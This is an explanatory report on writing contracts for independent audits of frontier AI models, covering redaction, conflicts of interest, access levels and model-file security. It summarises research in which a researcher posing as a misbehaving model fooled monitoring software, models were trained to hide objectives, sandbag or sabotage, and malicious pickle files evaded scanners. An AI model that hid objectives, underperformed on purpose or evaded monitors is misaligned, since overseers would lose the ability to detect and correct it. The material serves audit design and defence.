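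The original plan allowed two days on site. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back and, on the third visit, supplied a much fuller set. In total, they spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts, and they substantially revised and expanded the report. They list the unreliability of some logs among the limitations.

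OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, which the published terms did not require. If it had kept to the original two days, the public would have had a report on a sample the company had selected. The contract should therefore give the auditor the right to ask for more data and time, and require it to report any refusal.

A weak clause on questions usually reads "the parties will agree the scope". The finished report then lists the topics covered but not the questions the auditor wanted to ask and could not. METR partly protected itself against this by publishing a general list of questions that an outside inquiry into such an incident should answer. It did so on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. Anyone can compare that list with the agreed one and see which questions are missing, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The insurer's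 auditor can likewise publish its standard questions before it approaches any company, then publish the ones the company declined.

### Who may redact the report

Some secrecy is legitimate. If the auditor finds a request that reliably makes the coding model produce exploits, publishing it would help the criminals the insurer is worried about. The company also has trade secrets to keep from rivals. But a clause that protects this information can also let the company withhold results that are merely embarrassing.

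Suppose the testers get a working exploit for 9 of the 100 targets, when the agreed limit is 5%. A company with an unlimited right to redact non-public information could remove the figure as commercially sensitive. The report might then state, truthfully, that the safeguards "stopped most attempts". If the contract also forbids the auditor to mention redactions, the insurer will not learn that a figure was removed.

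For the OpenAI inquiry, the investigators had secured the right to outline its scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR marked these changes and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented.

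METR's next exercise, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, put more strain on the arrangement. Its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty.

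METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but for the public version Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

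Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report. He also suggested that Congress should want to see the full version and could subpoena the company.

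McCandlish's argument has some force, because a safety audit should not publish a method for speeding up AI research. But the argument does not help a reader judge whether the estimate of "twice as fast" is right. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. A second expert might well reach a different conclusion from the same material, but outsiders do not have access to it.

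The right to disclose redactions was still useful. Without it, the report's confident estimate would have seemed to rest on a few benchmark scores and interviews, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the main evidence had been redacted.

The contract for the coding model can go further. It should list the permitted grounds for redaction, such as working attack methods and named trade secrets, and state that the answers to the agreed questions may not be redacted. The audit is meant to find the number of targets for which testers got an exploit, so that number can never be confidential. Where the company removes something, the auditor marks the place, gives the ground and states whether a conclusion depends on the removed material. The insurer's expert can read the full version under a confidentiality agreement.

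### Conflicts of interest

If a report's only disclosure about independence is the sentence "the auditor is independent of the company", the disclosure clause was probably weak. The insurer needs to know what the auditor received from the company, what work it did there before and what it hopes to get from the company in future.

An auditor's earlier work for a developer can compromise its independence, and this is easy to overlook. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs that outsiders do for AI developers: confirming the developer's own tests, examining its safety claims with different methods, and contributing expertise that the developer lacks, for example by designing specialised tests. All three are useful, but an auditor that designed a developer's hacking tests would be checking its own work if it later confirmed them.

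The inquiry at OpenAI had a more unusual conflict of interest. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. METR found errors in the analysis and noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. METR saw no lies but was not confident it would have detected them. The investigators could not have read everything by hand in the time available, so disclosing the conflict was probably the best option left. With more time, an auditor could have checked a sample with a model from another developer.

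METR itself stresses the conflict created by its need for continued access. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it acknowledges that its reliance on good relationships influenced the design of the exercise and made it fairly reluctant to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In the OpenAI inquiry, the investigators knew that a harsh report might deter other companies from calling in outsiders after an incident, and this affected their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

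A reader commenting on the online summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* called these the structural limits of voluntary evaluation, in which the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

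METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise the companies it reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion, after reviewing the August edition, that the public text "overall understates" how much Anthropic's development was accelerating.

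These findings are uncomfortable to publish about a partner. They are stronger evidence against dishonest conclusions than against omissions, because nobody can count the unflattering claims that an evaluator left out. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice if the auditor is just as strict with flattering ones. Insurers will find it harder to accept an auditor that avoids comparing companies, because they have to charge riskier companies more.

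### Evaluators inside the company

The October 2026 dispute over editorial control concerned embedded evaluators, outside staff who work temporarily inside an AI company. METR had already tried this on a small scale. Early in the year, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempts. In the autumn, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks and found several new weaknesses.

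An outsider with an ordinary account could not have run either test. But an auditor who works alongside a company's engineers also learns a lot that is unrelated to the audit, and AI companies fear that this information will reach their rivals.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

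Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

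The Reuters account relies on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. A right to approve goes further than a right to comment, because it lets a company stop publication as well as correct errors. Anthropic would hold that right over the evaluators in the weakest position to refuse. An insurer who brings in a new auditor should expect to be offered terms that require the company's approval to publish.

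The companies also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce leaks, but staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator limited to one company depends even more on that company. There are also few qualified evaluators, so exclusive contracts could leave some developers without one.

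Evaluators can reduce the fear of leaks in other ways. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use code names. These precautions help but don't guarantee secrecy. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

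More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still unsettled in October. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups, described earlier, also grant deep access, and their value to readers will depend on the same clauses.

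### The companies' own guidance

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum took a cautious position, holding that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work and do not replace it. In its account, developers bring in assessors when and to the extent they think it useful, give them the minimum information necessary, and expect them to follow confidentiality agreements. The Forum calls independent judgement a mark of a good assessment, but it proposes no contract terms to protect that independence and leaves funding and the rules for sharing findings to future work.

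OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is much more demanding about the tests themselves, and lists what a test report should disclose. OpenAI asks evaluators measuring its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through its Codex agent. This is a reasonable precaution against scores that are too low, provided evaluators may also use other software. But OpenAI makes the disclosures subject to security and confidentiality concerns, and the playbook does not cover pay, redaction rights or conflicts of interest.

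By September, OpenAI had gone further. It said that companies and assessors should agree scope and access before testing, and that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while companies protected sensitive information. In a little over a year, the published positions have shifted substantially in the auditor's favour. But every version has kept an exception for confidential information, and an exception of this kind allowed Anthropic to remove most of METR's best evidence.

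### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent report is of limited use to the insurer if the company ignores it. The most systematic evidence on this so far is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and colleagues. It extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

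The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They documented some policy uptake by governments or other policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

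OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* is more favourable, and credits testing by US and UK government institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. The two accounts are compatible, because a company may fix a fault quietly or announce a new filter without mentioning who showed that it was needed, and a general acknowledgement like OpenAI's would not meet the study's definition. If companies publicly credited the evaluator for one in three of the repairs they made, the 14% of findings with a documented response would mean they had acted on about 42%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio. The 14% therefore covers only responses that outsiders can confirm, and is a lower bound on how often companies respond.

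An insurer can give credit for a repair only if it can confirm the repair was made. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for companies to respond, make repairs and let someone verify them. The insurer can write a small version of this into its contract, giving the company, say, 30 days after each adverse finding to state in writing what it will change, or why it will change nothing, and requiring the auditor to publish the answer.

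The contract should also pay for a second test. Suppose the testers get exploits for 9 of the 100 targets, the company adjusts its filter, and the auditor tries the same 100 again and gets none. The company may only have blocked those nine. The auditor should hold back new private targets for the retest, let the testers change tactics, and publish both results, so that the insurer can see how the model performed before the company knew what to fix.

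## Deciding how much access, data and computing power the auditor needs

The right to publish is of little use to an auditor who hasn't seen enough to reach a conclusion. Before the insurer's auditor can start the capability and safeguard tests on the coding model, the company has to decide which versions of the model the auditor may use, how many requests it may send and what else it may examine. Negotiations tend to centre on access to the model's internals, but the number of requests and the computing power available for the tests can matter more, depending on the question.

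### From text output to the company's records

An auditor with black-box access sends requests and reads the answers. Only this kind of access shows directly what a customer or a criminal would get, so the safeguard test needs it even if the company grants other access too. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat it as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the particular system and works with any system design.

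Some black-box access is much better than a customer's account. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in black-box access a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, the ability to turn the filters on or off, and the model's written reasoning. These let the auditor tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it, which is essential for the capability test.

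The next level of access is to word probabilities, which the model computes for every candidate word before it picks one. An auditor who can read them can measure how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose the model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 times. An auditor who sees only text needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, but one who sees the probabilities needs only one request. This works less well for long answers such as exploits, because there are too many possible working versions to add up their probabilities.

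Charnock and colleagues class both word probabilities and fine-tuning as "grey-box" access. Fine-tuning here means training the model further on examples that the auditor chooses. It can bring out skills that prompts miss. It also shows what the model could do after someone has altered it, which matters if customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights.

Activations are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, between the request and the answer. An auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as the one that accompanies a false statement, even when the text looks innocent. Full white-box access adds gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The auditor can then calculate which attack is likely to work instead of guessing, as a black-box tester must, and can alter activations partway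 through an answer.

Searching the training data may show an auditor where a behaviour came from, which even full access to the weights may not reveal. For the coding model, the search could also show how much exploit code the model learned from. Company records help the auditor check the company's own claims, for example by showing whether internal tests contradicted the published ones.

Charnock and colleagues combine these items into three access levels. AL1 provides black-box access, limited information and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses to each request, and AL3 adds activations, gradients and full internal reports. These levels are easily confused with the assurance levels (AALs) in the insurer's scope statement, which describe how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves. An audit that lasts one afternoon justifies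 very little confidence, even with AL3 access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought the companies could provide AL2 access, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, give the main reasons. No sample of requests can cover everything a user might type, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester thought of. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (planted triggers that change a model's behaviour).

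In the same year, Cen and Alur accepted that some audits might need more than black-box access, and asked which ones. The best-known evidence comes from a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective was to exploit odd biases that can arise in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained their model to pursue it. A later copy of the model recommended films, added needless decimal places to numbers and encouraged people to vote. Each habit looks like a harmless quirk, and the auditors had to work out the common cause.

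According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective, but their success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without the data failed. It had only API access, while a successful team had both the weights and the data. The game therefore shows that an auditor limited to an API can miss a hidden objective, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data alone would have been enough.

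*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%, so extra computing power helped a great deal. But these agents already had tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data, and Anthropic found both to be key. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

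*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built the copy from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two unusual ways of prompting had drawn out information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but both failed almost completely on the copy. The researchers also found a feature (a recurring pattern of activations) in the copy that was active when the model exploited the biases, but they are unsure whether an auditing team would have understood what the feature meant.

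Later results are less favourable to white-box methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and set an AI investigator to find the behaviours. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. The best tool was black-box and raised success to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. White-box tools helped with some easier models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

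Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often underused a tool or could not separate the tool's useful output from noise. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might get more from the same access. An insurer should still be wary of paying for white-box access if the auditor has never used it successfully on a model with a known fault.

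Fine-tuning has worked better on models that hide their abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had auditors look for models trained to underperform on tests. Checking outputs failed against models that had learned to imitate a weaker one, but probes did somewhat better. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. It also improved some honest models, so the auditors still could not reliably tell which models had been underperforming. This matters less to the insurer, whose capability test is meant to measure what the model can do.

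Text is often enough for an audit if nothing is hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor about 2,100 test conversations for each of five models. They had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. With the automated report alone, the auditor would have caught only one saboteur, because averages over thousands of conversations obscured the worst ones.

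### Trading access for data and computing power

These experiments mostly compare one kind of access with another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, data and compute together. Access was the number of model layers the auditor could read, starting from the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in the auditor's probe.

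The framework has seven steps. The researcher chooses an audit question, a measure of success and a design for the probe, then lists the resources and the amounts of each to try. Next, the researcher trains and scores a probe at every combination of amounts, repeats this with other probe designs and keeps the best score for each combination. Finally, the researcher draws level curves through combinations that score the same.

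On a graph with the number of queries on one axis and depth of access on the other, a level curve connects points where the audit is equally accurate, much as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. If the curve slopes so that the auditor can give up some access and keep the same accuracy by adding queries, queries can replace access. Adding queries does not affect accuracy where the curves run parallel to the queries axis.

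Goyal and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average decisions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether the developer returned the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
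| Detect whether a reply is a lie | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the first task, the probe estimates a gap that lies between 0 and 1. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone. By the same reasoning, an auditor checking the insurer's 5% limit, which also concerns outputs, needs many tests more than access to the activations.

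For the other two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

An auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50 at detecting swapped answers, regardless of the number of queries or the size of its probe. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, and access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it kept input information that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, while larger probes rarely helped.

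The trade-off between access and data was clearest in lie detection. Access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Raising the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to any layer, but only 0.06 with access to the last one. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no layers scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer, so access to one layer helped roughly as much as thirty times the data. Only an auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

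The trade-off between access and data also varied between models. Using the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Mistral was the only model on which extra data could make up for missing layers. An access requirement based on tests of Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

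Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can substitute for one another, whereas Charnock and colleagues think different aspects of access do not appear to be interchangeable. The results partly support both views. More queries help when the visible output contains some information about the answer. No amount of data was enough in the swapped-answer task, because the yes-or-no decision contained no such information.

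The first two tasks provide little evidence about frontier models. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, for a total of 865 parameters. The largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the classifier it audited, but any probe an auditor could build for a frontier model would be far smaller than the model. The probe learned to estimate the gap by training on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps were known, and no auditor has that many frontier models with known gaps. Results from a 16-unit middle layer also don't show which of a large model's many layers will be informative.

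The language models are much more realistic, but the lies were simple. The models were instructed to deceive and gave wrong answers about statements they otherwise judged correctly. When the researchers tested the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the score was close to chance for two of the models. More training data often slightly lowered the scores on these other kinds of lies, probably because the probe had adapted too closely to the lies it was trained on. An auditor who reports that a lie detector is 99% accurate should say which lies it was trained on.

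This study's definition of "compute" also leaves out some of the computing power an auditor has to pay for. In the insurer's capability test, most of the computing power goes into running the model itself. If the auditor allows ten attempts at each of 100 targets and 100 million tokens per attempt, the test uses up to 100 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $100,000, a large part of the budget for an AAL-1 audit. The contract should state who pays for the tokens and set rate limits high enough for the test to finish on time.

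The time available limits how much access, data and computing power an auditor can use. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and have little use for extra documents because they lack the time to read them. The insurer's six weeks should be enough for its two tests, but not for a search for hidden objectives as well.

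### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies have good reasons to restrict access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its architecture, and a thief with the weights would have the model itself. A version that never refuses would be useful to the criminals the insurer is worried about. An auditor who works for several companies may accidentally carry know-how between them. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain material.

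Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary APIs to extract training data and copy a model's abilities, so refusing deeper access reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Companies and auditors can reduce them further by working on site, through a secure remote connection or in stages.

In an on-site audit, the weights and documents stay in the company's building. The auditor uses monitored machines, and the most sensitive material stays in a room where nobody can copy it. Brundage and colleagues compare this with mergers, in which a "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. By the autumn of 2026,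 METR had worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is now feasible for at least some evaluators. However, working on site does not guarantee deep access. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could not query the main model involved.

With secure remote access, the auditor sends an analysis to the company's servers and receives only the result. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access when the auditor can run any process on the model without copying its parameters. The company should also be unable to watch the tests, because it could train the next version to pass them. Secure enclaves, which isolate a computation from the machine's owner as well as from outsiders, are meant to protect both the company and the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one using OpenMined's PySyft software, but Brundage and colleagues note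 that the trials covered only small systems not in commercial use. An insurer should not yet rely on an enclave for a frontier model.

Staged disclosure gives the auditor only what the current question requires. For the coding model, the company might first provide a list of safeguards and a yes-or-no statement on whether its internal hacking tests contradict its public claim. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement. If the auditor's results come close to the 5% limit, the company supplies its test methods and sample sizes. The auditor reads full transcripts and filter thresholds only on site, through an account that expires. For training data, the auditor could submit searches and receive counts instead of documents, which would protect most personal information.

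Where technical safeguards fall short, contracts can bind the auditor to confidentiality, make it liable for leaks and set up quick mediation when the two sides disagree about a request. But the company should not be able to refuse a request merely by citing security. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. For example, if the coding company will not supply a version of its model without refusals, the insurer should assume that the model is skilled at hacking and price the policy accordingly.

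### Minimum access for common questions

No standard yet specifies what access each audit question requires. The minimums below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and difficult cases may need more.

| Audit question | Minimum access | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can an ordinary criminal get a working exploit from the product? | Black-box access to the product as sold, with high rate limits and permission to attack it | A few requests will miss attacks that need persistence |
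| What could the model do if someone bypassed the safeguards? | Black-box access to a version without refusals or filters, with tools and a large token budget | Refusals look the same as lack of skill |
| Does the auditor see the same version as customers? | Deployment records, and the right to repeat tests from an unannounced customer account | The company could send the auditor's requests to a stricter version |
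| How likely is a rare, short response? | Word probabilities | Sampling may take thousands of requests |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning on a few correct answers | A model can convincingly imitate a weaker one |
| What could a customer turn the model into? | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Tests of the original model do not cover altered versions |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Activations and searchable training data | In the 2025 game, the team with only API access failed |
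| Did someone plant a backdoor? | Weights and training history | The tester is unlikely to guess the trigger |
| Do the company's own tests support its claims? | Full internal reports and test transcripts | A summary can leave out unfavourable runs |
| Has the company trained models it has not disclosed? | Records of computing power across the whole company | Access to one model reveals nothing about the others |

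## Checking the model's files, origin and training history

Without sending the model any requests, an auditor can check its files, who produced them and what went into its training.

Suppose the company built its coding model by fine-tuning an open-weight model it downloaded from the hosting site Hugging Face. The insurer is exposed to strangers' mistakes and malice as well as the company's. The downloaded file could contain code that attacks the company's servers when someone opens it, or the model could contain behaviour that an earlier owner planted. An auditor with only API access can't check for either, so the company has to give the auditor access to its files on site or run the checks while the auditor watches.

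### Model files that run code

A model file is mostly numbers, but developers often save them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction can import a function from a Python library and another can call it, so an attacker can insert a command that runs when someone loads the model. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* mentions that the security company JFrog found code of this kind in roughly 100 models on Hugging Face.

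A static scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a blocklist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of permitted ones. A dynamic scanner loads the file in isolation and records what happens.

ModelAudit is a static scanner that the AI-testing company Promptfoo released as open source in March 2026. It covers more than 42 file formats and also looks for known vulnerabilities and embedded passwords. Chhabria, who develops it, reports that it raised no false alarms in a final run on 100 models and found 16 problems in 11 test files, where the rival ModelScan found 3. These figures depend on what counts as a correct detection. ModelAudit rated a Tagalog language model "critical" because its file used a loading pattern that also occurs in attacks. Chhabria counts this as a correct detection, but he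 doesn't show that the file does anything harmful.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) independently tested five other open tools, but not ModelAudit. They inserted each of three new kinds of attack into 1,000 models, and scanned 3,000 popular models that they presumed harmless.

| Tool | Method | Attacks caught (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
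| Picklescan | Static, blocklist | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Static, blocklist | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Static, allowlist | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist applied during loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling caught every attack by flagging almost everything. The researchers designed the attacks to evade scanners, so the two zeros make the tools look weaker than they are. Picklescan did catch all five samples of an older attack. In the attack that the tools missed most often, the victim also installs a Python package that replaces a permitted function with a harmful one of the same name, so the auditor should check any packages and scripts that come with a model, as well as the model file.

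Attackers have also got malicious files past scanners in practice. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes models whose pickle files were broken. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, but Python carries out the instructions one by one, so it would run the harmful ones before reaching the break. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* describes another flaw, which let an attacker bypass the scan by giving a pickle file a common PyTorch file extension. The developers fixed such flaws quickly, but a blocklist still misses any dangerous function that hasn't been added to it. *The Art of Hide and Seek* identifies 133 functions that attackers could exploit, 89% of which got past even the best scanner.

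Dynamic scanning can also miss attacks. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates a pickle file that uses pathlib, a Python standard library module, to write to a file of the attacker's choice. ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner, passed the pickle file because it did not class writing files as malicious.

Safetensors files are safer than pickle files because they store the model's numbers and no executable code. Chhabria recommends the format to anyone who can use it, but he cites 2025 research in which about 45% of popular Hugging Face models still used pickle. He also warns that attackers can target the conversion process. The coding company should convert its downloaded model on an isolated machine and keep the original file for the auditor to scan.

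### What a signature proves

A harmless file may still be the wrong file. Cryptographic signing lets a user check that a model is the one its publisher released. With the free signing service Sigstore, it works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It writes the hashes and file paths into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
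2. The publisher proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The software signs the manifest, and a log that nobody can rewrite records the signature and certificate. If an insider secretly signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry.
4. The user verifies the signature, confirms that it belongs to the expected publisher, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

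The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. The software works with models of any format or size, and publishers can use their own keys instead of Sigstore. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop it, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. The software may still change, since Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) carried an "alpha" label in October 2025.

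A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since the named publisher signed them, but it is no evidence that the model is safe. Attackers can sign their own models under their own names, and a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still produce a valid signature. Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore's signatures cover neither the training data nor the model's answers. A customer who uses the coding model through the API therefore can't tell from a signature which version replied.

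The hashes are still useful to the insurer. If the audit report includes the hashes of version 4.1, anyone with access to the company's servers can later check whether the company is using the same files. Different hashes would suggest that the company has changed the model, which could mean that the audit has expired.

### A bill of materials for a model

A bill of materials lists what went into a model. A developer who posts as ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes it from a signature, which protects the files' integrity, and from a provenance statement, which describes how someone built the model. For the coding model, the list should include:

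- **Base model:** its name, version, publisher and hashes.
- **Data:** every dataset used in fine-tuning, with its source, collection date and hash.
- **Other models:** any model whose answers the company used as training examples.
- **Software:** the libraries used to train and load the model, with their versions.

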